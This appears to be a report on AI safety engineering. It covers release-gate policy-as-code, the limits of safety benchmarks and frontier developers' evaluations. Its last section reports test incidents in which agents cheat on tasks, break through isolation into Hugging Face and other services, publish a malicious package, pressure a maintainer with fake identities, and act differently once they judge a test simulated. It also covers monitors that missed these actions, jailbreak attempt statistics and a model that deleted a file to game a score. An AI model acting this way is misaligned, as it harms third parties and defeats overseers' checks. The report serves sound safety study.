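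That paper comes closest to testing the catalogue. Lu and colleagues went through the development of a chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant, from planning to monitoring, and matched patterns to the risks at each stage. They also added two patterns as a result, including blind testing. They say the case demonstrates that the catalogue is useful, but they did not count the problems that the patterns found or prevented, or compare the chatbot with one built without the patterns. The case shows that an engineer can find a relevant pattern for most risks, which is helpful, but it does not show that the patterns work.

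The paper calls the testing step "relatively straight forward". That may have been true for that kind of chatbot, because experts wrote the replies in advance and the software chose among them. At two minutes each, a reviewer could read all of a chatbot's 200 replies in under seven hours. A language model writes a new reply each time, so the bank's reviewers can read only a sample.

Tools in this field usually haven't been tested for effectiveness. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools, including checklists, documentation templates and fairness software. Most of the evaluations were small laboratory studies of usability, meaning how easily people could use the tool. Few considered effectiveness, which would require evidence that the tool changed how companies develop AI or the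 results of that development. Usability studies can't provide this evidence, because a team may find a checklist easy to complete and still release the same product it would have released without it.

### Responsible AI in MLOps

Software engineers have also published many designs for building responsible AI checks into MLOps. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed this research in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. Their search of six databases returned 2,590 records. They read 455 papers in full and kept 29, then added 11 by following citations and four from the programmes of recent conferences and workshops, for a total of 44.

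The two screeners often disagreed about which papers qualified. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and only 0.28 for full texts. If each screener had wanted to keep 10% of the 455 full texts, a kappa of 0.28 would mean they agreed on about 87% of the papers, mostly because both rejected them. Of the roughly 75 papers that at least one screener wanted to keep, both would have wanted only 16. The screeners settled their differences by discussion. Another pair might have chosen a noticeably different set, so the review's broad findings are more reliable than its exact counts.

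The evidence rarely comes from long use. The 44 studies range from conceptual frameworks and prototypes to case studies and deployments. Nirujan and colleagues found several strong prototypes and controlled experiments, but fewer studies that showed long-term use in production. They gave priority to papers with technical detail and mature evidence, which should have made the field look better than it is. However, a literature search can't find a release gate that a company has run for years without writing about it.

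Some of the measurements are also weak evidence about safety. Reda and colleagues, for example, built a phishing detector with a monitor that detected changes in incoming data within 18 seconds while the system handled 2,300 requests a second. The monitor is evidently fast enough for a busy service, but we can't infer from its speed how much fraud it would prevent.

A registry from the American College of Radiology comes closer to a proven pattern. Coombs and colleagues describe how it monitors AI that reads medical scans at several healthcare facilities. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each radiologist's written report, and the registry compares this with the AI's prediction. Staff can then investigate any disagreements. The language model sometimes makes mistakes, so a disagreement does not prove that the scan-reading AI was wrong. But several organisations use the same method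 on real cases, so it has known uses.

Two studies in the review examined which tools developers had adopted in public code. Zampetti and colleagues analysed 53,925 open-source projects and found that tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for monitoring drift or validating a model after deployment. Foalem and colleagues examined 85 projects that already used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. Even these projects rarely logged fairness or privacy measures, so an auditor would have had little to inspect. Nirujan and colleagues conclude that developers readily adopt tools with an immediate benefit and resist tools that require restructuring their systems.

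### How policy-as-code works

Policy-as-code is the part of this research closest to the bank's release gate. Suppose the bank's rule lets a new version of the assistant go live only after it has responded to at least 3,000 prompts from the current test set without a harmful answer.

An engineer first breaks the rule into conditions that software can check and writes them in a language such as Rego. A program called a policy engine then applies them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a widely used engine, the Open Policy Agent, which receives a structured file of facts from another program and returns a decision. The engine is separate from the programs that query it, so the bank could use one engine for all its products.

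When the team tries to release version 4.2, the release software sends the engine the test record.

| Fact | Condition | Value for this release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Same as the version to be released | 4.2 | Pass |
| Test set | Current edition (September) | June edition | Fail |
| Prompts answered | At least 3,000 | 3,000 | Pass |
| Harmful answers | 0 | 0 | Pass |

The engine blocks the release because the team used an old test set, and the release software keeps the previous version in place. In the MLOps review, Butt and colleagues propose a gate that fails closed, so missing evidence blocks a release just as bad evidence does. Otherwise a team could pass the gate by not running the test.

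The software then stores the decision, the reasons and the test record as audit evidence. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) applies this method to the EU's AI Act, with checks before deployment, at the release gate and during operation. It labels the evidence with the relevant article of the Act, so an auditor could find everything on human oversight by looking up Article 14.

One set of rules may serve quite different products. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a trial that applied the same rules to a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system and recorded the results in a standard NIST format. When a check failed, the software also produced a repair plan linked to the finding. R. Cilla Ugarte, one of the paper's authors, founded the company that maintains the software. The trial is reasonable evidence that the rules can be reused across products, but two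 demonstrations can't show that they make products safer.

### What a policy engine can't check

The policy engine in this example checks the test record, not the assistant's answers. If the scoring program missed 12 harmful answers, the record would still show zero harmful answers and the engine would approve the release. What a rule can achieve in code therefore depends on the source of the facts it checks.

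| Safety rule | What software can check |
|---|---|
| The agent refunds only the customer's own orders | The whole rule, from the order database |
| An employee approves refunds above £200 | That an employee approved, but not how carefully |
| Fewer than 0.1% of answers are harmful | The test result, which depends on the sample and the scoring |
| Advice suits the customer's circumstances | Only that a qualified person reviewed a sample |

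*Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that policy-as-code tools are effective for access control but are not designed to handle claims about how an AI system reached a decision. Even access rules need some adaptation for agents. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a conventional policy covers the user, the device and the data, but has no field for the action. The shop would have to add fields for the refund amount and the order.

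Companies may be tempted to check only that a document exists, because software can do that easily. *Governance-as-Code* includes a check that the summary the AI Act requires from the supplier of the underlying model is present and machine-readable. This is a fair compromise, since the deployer never had the supplier's detailed data, but a vague summary in the right format would presumably pass.

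Another difficulty is that test results vary from run to run. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of answering 3,000 new prompts without a harmful answer. If the team runs the test ten times, with new prompts each time, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. The bank should therefore limit the number of attempts. Software can enforce that limit very well, but it helps less when the scoring is unstable. Bena and colleagues, also in the MLOps review, found that a language model used as a judge could change its verdict when they rearranged equivalent prompts and examples. The gate might then block a version and later approve the same version.

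People also have to keep the rules up to date. Nirujan and colleagues found that many systems still depend on someone to interpret a broad principle and choose the threshold. Two departments can turn the same principle into different rules. Either rule may become outdated when the law or the model changes, and the engine will still apply it as written.

### Open evaluation software

Free software now provides a standard way to produce the test results that a policy engine needs. The best-known example is probably Inspect, released in May 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Inspect divides a test into three parts. The dataset contains the prompts and, usually, the expected answers or notes for grading. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer, which can be a single request to a model or a long task for an agent with tools. The scorer grades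 the answer by matching text, by asking another model or by running the user's own code.

Inspect also standardises much of the work of running a test. It connects to models from different companies in the same way, can repeat each prompt several times, and can run an agent's commands in an isolated environment. It records the settings, messages and scores in a common log format. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains ready-made versions of published benchmarks. If the bank connected its whole assistant as the solver, another bank could substitute its own assistant and rerun the same test.

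Inspect has known uses outside the institute. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of frontier models, moved to it from its own software, Vivaria. But both organisations specialise in testing. A deployer that uses Inspect still has to decide what counts as a harmful answer, how many to allow and who may waive the result, so two banks could run it on the same assistant and reach opposite decisions about release. The deployer also has to supply questions about its own product, such as a particular bank's loans, and three-quarters of the teams in Pan and colleagues' case studies had no fixed test set of their own.

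CSIRO has continued to write patterns in this area. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes architectural patterns for the environments where evaluators test AI.

### Are patterns unwritten, unproven or unused?

There are many written patterns for responsible AI but far fewer for safety evaluation, and the CSIRO entries are closer to outlines than to designs a team could build from. This is probably the easiest shortage to fix. An experienced engineer could add sample sizes, pass marks and a waiver rule to the acceptance testing pattern fairly quickly, but adding known uses would require finding companies that had tried the pattern.

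For access control and monitoring, adoption is the larger problem. The Open Policy Agent has reached the highest maturity level set by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees it, and several companies sell monitoring tools. Yet drift monitoring is uncommon in open-source projects, and only a fifth of the Australian organisations surveyed had robust processes for it. Besides time and budget pressures on product teams, Deng and colleagues point to a lack of tools and methods that fit practitioners' daily work.

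For release gates on products built with language models, the main shortage is of proven patterns. A manager who has to delay a launch for a 3,000-prompt test can't look up what such a gate caught at another bank, how often it blocked a sound version or what it cost. Some reluctance to adopt one is therefore reasonable, but it also prolongs the shortage. A pattern can gain known uses only if some companies adopt it before the evidence exists and then publish the results, including the faults that customers found after the product had passed.

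## What makes safety evaluation hard to standardise?

Even if one bank published the full record of its release gate, another bank could not safely copy the questions and the pass mark. The second bank's assistant might search the web, serve customers in another language or run on a newer version of the model, and any of these can change the result. The second bank could still reuse much of the method, including the order of the steps, the form of the record and the statistical methods.

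### What does a benchmark score measure?

Most shared safety tests are benchmarks, and a good benchmark needs construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. This is hard to achieve even for well-defined skills. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging test that gave points for output that matched the text in a certain file. The AI system deleted the file and produced no text, which earned it an almost perfect score.

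Safety is much harder to define than debugging. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recorded which risks each one covered, how it quantified them, and how it connected the resulting number to harm outside the test.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
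| Uses pass-or-fail proportions as its main or only measure | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Takes its definitions from an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative. Even so, the lack of severity levels is a serious obstacle to reusing an existing test. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, giving the wrong opening time for a branch would count as much as disclosing an account balance.

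A benchmark also can't show how often users will encounter a failure, because its designers decide how many prompts each topic gets. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines, and prevalence is how common that kind of request is in real use. They applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, taking prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four published results do not follow from the formula, so the last column below is recalculated from their inputs.

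| Type of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The model refused violent requests least often, but unrefused sexual requests would be about six times as common as unrefused violent ones. For a company whose users rarely ask for sexual content, unrefused violent requests could be more common. The correction is useful, but it assumes that the model would refuse real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's. It also treats every unrefused request as a failure, although a good answer to a question about self-harm may be safer than a refusal.

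People who label answers for safety benchmarks often disagree about what is harmful. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five benchmark developers. One had built a mental-health benchmark and needed repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling, because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree. Another thought a benchmark should record such disagreement, since people in different parts of the world hold different stereotypes. Keeping only the cases everyone agrees on makes scores more consistent, but it removes the cases where organisations' standards are most likely to differ.

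The interviewees who worked in industry evaluated their own companies' products with red teaming, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews, mostly with people from the researchers' own networks, can't show how common this is. But benchmark developers have good reason to believe in benchmarks, so their reluctance to use them is worth taking seriously.

### Different uses need different measures

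An employer might want a hiring tool to shortlist equal shares of men and women, on the assumption that similar shares of each are suitable. The same fairness measure could do harm in diagnosis. Suppose a disease affects 100 of 1,000 people in one group and 20 of 1,000 in another. A tool that flags 60 people in each group meets this measure, but it must miss at least 40 sick people in the first group and wrongly flag at least 40 healthy people in the second. A hospital would do better to compare the share of sick people that the tool finds in each group.

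Two employers may also need different measures. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, gives the example of a hiring tool that could favour recall or precision. Recall is the share of strong candidates that the tool finds, and precision is the share of shortlisted candidates who are strong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong. One tool shortlists 300 people, including 95 of the strong ones, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 32%. Another shortlists 60, including 54 of the strong ones, for a recall of 54% and a precision of 90%. Which tool is better depends on how many wasted interviews the employer would accept to avoid missing a strong applicant.

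Averaging scores across types of harm also hides choices about how much each type should count. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models with 25 prompts in each of ten areas. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software. The prompts were few, but chance can't explain a gap that large. An average that weights both areas equally would make a model intended for a bank look safer than it is, because impersonation is one of the main threats there.

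The number of users matters for some decisions but not others. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

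Dividing the estimates of harm by the number of conversations reverses the ranking, with Claude Sonnet 5 about 50% worse per conversation. These figures are rough because they depend on assumed usage and an automated grader. Still, a health ministry would want the total harm, while a school choosing an assistant would want the harm per conversation.

### One model in two products

A model's score may not apply to a product built on it, much as good object recognition did not show that Xia and Zhu's self-parking car was safe. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence, using 401 questions from two benchmarks, BBQ for social bias and SafetyBench for several kinds of safety.

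They put the questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. They did this with and without web search, asked every question three times under each condition, and collected 4,812 responses within a week.

| Correct answers on SafetyBench | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| API | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| ChatGPT website | 85.9% | 84.4% |

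Suppose a bank uses the API for two staff assistants, a plain one that answers from the model alone and one that can search the web, and sets a pass mark of 85% on SafetyBench. On these figures, the plain assistant gets 11.5% of answers wrong and passes, while the search assistant gets 19.4% wrong and fails. If the bank tested only the plain assistant, it would approve both. If it averaged the two scores, it would get 84.6%, which would block the plain assistant and overstate the search assistant's score by four points.

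The scores can differ because a search tool gives the model web text along with the question, so the answer depends partly on which pages the tool finds. The website also adds instructions and moderation that the API lacks. The audit did not establish which of these caused each difference. It did find that when both the API and the website could search, only about 4% of all the pages they cited for the same question were cited by both. An evaluator who checked the API's sources would therefore have seen few of the pages that website users saw.

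The bank's two assistants would need different test questions even if their scores were equal. The plain one may quote an interest rate that has changed since the developer trained the model. The search assistant can look up the current rate, but it may also rely on a fraudulent site or follow instructions hidden in a page. Tests for outdated answers reveal little about how it handles such pages, so it also needs tests with malicious pages. Those tests are irrelevant to the plain assistant, which can't open web pages.

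The audit covered one model and multiple-choice questions, so the size of these differences may not carry over to a bank's product. The evidence is strongest for the effect of search, which also lowered BBQ scores by three to four points. Encarnación and colleagues go further and argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That may be true, but the model declined to answer only six times in the audit, always on questions about bias, so the data are weak evidence about safeguards against dangerous requests.

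### Attacks and other languages

A test with ordinary customers' questions does not measure resistance to attack, and results from attack tests are even harder to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, found that the success of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) depended on the attacker's assumed access, the number of attempts, the defences and the method of judging success. It found no single protocol covering these factors that developers applied consistently to the leading models.

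The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker succeeds within n attempts with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, so two companies could report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same system. Real attackers may do better than 63% because they learn from each failure, or worse because some requests never work. A bank that locks an account after five suspicious messages needs a different test from a company that offers anonymous, unlimited access.

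A model's safety can also vary by language. Contreras cites research in which models that followed safety rules in English broke the same rules in languages with less training data. Most models learn mainly from English text, and most safety tests are in English too, so developers can easily miss the problem. Translating the tests would help only partly. A bank with Polish-speaking customers would also need questions about frauds and insults common in Polish, which an English test set would not contain. The bank would have to test a current model to learn how much its safety differs between the two languages.

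### Results and tests both go out of date

A test result applies only to the version tested, and suppliers can change a model without notice. Encarnación and colleagues accessed the model they audited under a name ending in "latest", so anyone who repeats the audit under that name may test a different model. A deployer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep the tested version, but one that rents a model depends on the supplier to keep that version available.

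Yu and colleagues recommend recording the date of access, the settings, the exact instructions to the model, and the version of any model that judged the answers. The bank can use this record to see what has changed and decide which tests to repeat, although results can still go out of date.

Tests also go out of date. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can enter the training data of later models, which may then recall the answers. One of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed estimates an expiry date for every dataset he publishes. Harms change as well. He gave the example of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, advice that has recently become common online. Only he regularly updated his benchmark. The others had no plans to, partly because of the expense and partly because they didn't know whether anyone was using their work.

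A benchmark can also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, mostly of general ability, in which 29 had largely stopped doing so. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, so this often happens quickly.

Replacing old questions keeps a test relevant but prevents direct comparison with earlier results. The bank could reduce this problem by running the old and new question sets on the same version of its assistant before retiring the old set.

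### How aviation and security testing handle varied uses

Other industries have shared methods despite very different products. The standard DO-178C covers all aircraft software, from flight controls to seat-back films. It divides software into five levels by how severe the consequences of a failure would be, and the level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Yu and colleagues point to a similar system in industrial safety, the Safety Integrity Levels, which translate acceptable risk into target probabilities of dangerous failure. Each level is ten times as strict as the one below.

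Cybersecurity specialists use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. The score comes from fixed questions, such as whether an attacker would need a password. A company can adjust the score for its own circumstances, for instance if the affected computer is not connected to the internet. Banks could have a similar scale for harmful AI answers, with common definitions of severity and adjustments for each product.

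These examples are good evidence that standards are possible even when uses vary. But aviation depends on conditions that AI deployers mostly lack. Engineers can trace aircraft software to written requirements, and they can't change an approved system without a formal process. A bank that rents a language model can't trace the model's answers to written requirements, and may not learn that the model has changed until customers notice.

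Security is the closer comparison, because attackers adapt and software changes constantly. Security testers share methods without expecting a universal pass mark. If hired specialists try to break into a company's network and fail, the company knows only that they found no way in during the time they had. A vulnerability score describes one known flaw and doesn't certify a whole product. The comparison therefore supports a common method and severity scale, but not a single safety score for every use. NIST likewise doubts, in a draft research plan, that any one meaningful measure could cover all of AI.

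### What organisations can share

NIST has begun to standardise the procedure. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidance from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The draft, NIST AI 800-2, is for technical staff at deployers as well as developers and outside evaluators. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

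Under NIST's draft best practices, evaluators should state what they want to measure and whether each benchmark measures it directly or is a proxy (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). They should also report the uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft treats internet access as an important decision, since a model might look up the answers. For the bank's search assistant, turning off the internet would prevent this but would mean testing a different product, so the bank would need private questions whose answers are not online.

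The draft advises that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. They work less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people, and much of safety evaluation involves such tasks. Encarnación and colleagues warn that evaluators who follow such guidance will miss important behaviour if they use only the API and count only correct answers. The draft does call for conditions close to real use, so much will depend on how strictly evaluators apply it.

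The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in July 2026. Under its guidance, scoring rules should be the same for every system in a comparison, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do. Evaluators should also check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance does not cover red teaming, tests of agents or the interpretation of results, so a deployer would still have to look elsewhere for methods for several parts of a release gate.

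Common documentation may be the easiest improvement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% margin in 52% of cases. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether such a difference comes from the model, the method or a mistake.

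*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a template for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. Evaluators who use it have to give a sample question, the number of questions, the model versions and the uncertainty, and state whether they registered the threshold in advance. A bank could use nearly the same form to report a test of loan advice, but its threshold would be quite different.

Statistical methods transfer well because they do not depend on the subject of the test. Encarnación and colleagues asked each question three times and got inconsistent answers on 6% to 21% of them, depending on the benchmark and the condition. A single run would not have shown this inconsistency. In a February 2026 report, NIST tried a statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions and so gives a more reliable margin of error. It applied the method to 22 language models and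 three benchmarks.

Organisations with the same task can share test questions. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary NIST programme that gives developers unseen data with common measures and scoring, starting with image analysis in areas such as genomics and public safety. Banks could similarly share a hidden set of fraud attempts, and each could add questions about its own products.

Gekker and colleagues propose practitioners' criteria for a useful evaluation, which can be divided along these lines. The table applies the criteria to the bank.

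| Criterion | What banks could share | What each bank must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic scenarios | A rule to test the whole product as customers use it | Which customers and attackers to imitate |
| Questions absent from training data | Private storage and replacement of leaked questions | Which products to cover |
| Clear difficulty | A common scale | How skilled an attacker to prepare for |
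| Coherent scoring | Definitions of each type of harm | How much worse one harm is than another |
| Known shelf life | An expiry date on every test set | How often it can afford to retest |

Gekker and colleagues also want a threshold to be easy to measure, closely connected to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a system has crossed it. Every bank could follow these rules and still choose a different number. But a whole industry could share some thresholds. Disclosing a customer's balance to a stranger does much the same damage at any bank, so a regulator could reasonably set one limit for all of them, while letting each bank set its own limit for giving customers the wrong opening times.

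These criteria come from experience, mostly in cybersecurity, and still need experimental testing, as Gekker and colleagues acknowledge. A useful trial would give several banks the same assistant and the same written procedure, then compare their release decisions. If the banks disagreed, their records should show whether they had measured different failure rates or had accepted different levels of risk.

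## How do frontier AI developers evaluate safety?

Frontier developers don't face the shortages of staff, money and knowledge of the underlying model that could explain much of a bank's difficulty with safety evaluation, and they run safety tests on a scale that few deployers could match. Yet in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests. Some fairly ordinary controls were missing in each case.

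### What developers test before release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Test results sometimes affect a release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

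Claude Mythos 5 is a useful example because Anthropic has described both its tests before release and what they missed. Some of the tests measure capability, or what a model can do. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began testing its models' hacking ability in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has added other benchmarks as the models improved. The system card for Mythos 5, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, includes two benchmarks for finding previously unknown software flaws. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information.

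Evaluators often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product to find out the most the underlying model can do. The results therefore describe the model, not the product customers use.

Alignment tests measure whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. In one business exercise, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has an internal red team, and outside companies build and help run some of Anthropic's tests.

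None of this showed Anthropic how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave. In a September assessment, the company said it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts and two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Because Anthropic wrote the test after the failure, this large improvement can't show whether its other tests would catch the next unfamiliar problem.

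Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens the evidence from any test, because a model that behaves well in one may not do so after release. In Anthropic's new exercise, the two later models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure what they would have done on a real network.

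### What developers publish

Outsiders see only part of this work. Stanford HAI checked which results developers had published for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It looked at nine benchmarks of general ability and nine of safety or other aspects of responsible AI. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible results on general ability and five of the 63 on responsible AI. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks, and four models had none.

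OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the count can't simply be applied to them. Stanford HAI's list uses Cybench for hacking ability, the set of 40 challenges that Anthropic started with in 2025. Neither of the two newer benchmarks that Anthropic mentions from the Mythos 5 system card is on the list, so a developer that replaced an old test with a harder one would appear to be disclosing less. A fair comparison of the newest models would need an updated list.

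Stanford HAI also cautions that the empty entries don't necessarily mean developers neglect safety, since they run internal evaluations, red teaming and alignment tests. Developers rarely report the results in a common form. A missing score may matter little to the developer's own engineers, given how poorly many safety benchmarks represent real harm, but it leaves a bank choosing between two suppliers with few results it can compare directly.

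Developers disclosed less about their models overall in 2025 than in 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them out of 100 for how much they reveal, and the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, the main gaps are in training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release. The fall is good evidence that outsiders know less about these companies' models, but it is only weak evidence of how much safety testing the companies do.

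### When tests reached real systems

The most serious incident came from the OpenAI security test in which agents left one another notes and reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. On 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

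The known damage was limited. Scientific American reported that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no evidence of changes to its public models. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first disclosure that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

The design of the test contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents with an apparently impossible task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. Most already had the correct answer because they had cheated, but they expected the grading software to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so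 continuing the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems, and grouped these into three incidents. Claude had been told it was offline, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment, had left the machines connected to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

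Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random 3,000 transcripts, it would have had only a 12% chance of seeing any of the six. A search this large depends on software, which also makes mistakes. The first search overlooked some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

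AISI, unlike the two companies, had intentionally given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

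Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in what must have been nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5's figures are much worse, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it left behind.

### Controls that existed but were not in use

The table compares the conditions that allowed the incidents to happen or continue.

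| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Agents broke through the isolation | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Task design | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 tasks | Instructions set no limits on where to search | Some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| Monitoring | Reasoning monitors did not cover these tests | No effective real-time monitoring | General network security only |
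| Time to detection | Eight days after the Hugging Face break-in | Up to about seven months | Up to three days |

Few of the missing controls would have had to be invented. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous behaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work. AISI had guidelines on isolating agents and used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. These organisations had at least the beginnings of repeatable solutions but did not apply them to every test.

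OpenAI estimates that its monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but it applies to the version in use in August, after OpenAI had spent weeks studying the incident. In a similar check by Anthropic, live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated.

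The safeguards around the public product may matter more. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when engineers added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But evaluators deliberately remove many of these safeguards to find out what the model can do. So they need controls outside the model, such as stronger isolation and a monitor that can stop a run, much as the online shop needed permission checks in its payment service.

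Staff also have to act on the warnings. The OpenAI team that noticed the unauthorised messages in May had also seen agents reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity disabled a shared service. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages were.

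OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. It is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like the waiver rule for the bank's release gate, these rules set out in advance who decides and what happens if the evidence is unclear.

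### Were the models or the companies at fault?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because it had told the models that they were offline. It changed its view after further experiments, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the network was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

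The same method undermined one of the more reassuring findings. An internal research model had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, and in July Anthropic gave this as one reason for cautious optimism. When researchers reran the model, it continued the attack on most attempts, so the original run was very weak evidence of how the model usually behaved.

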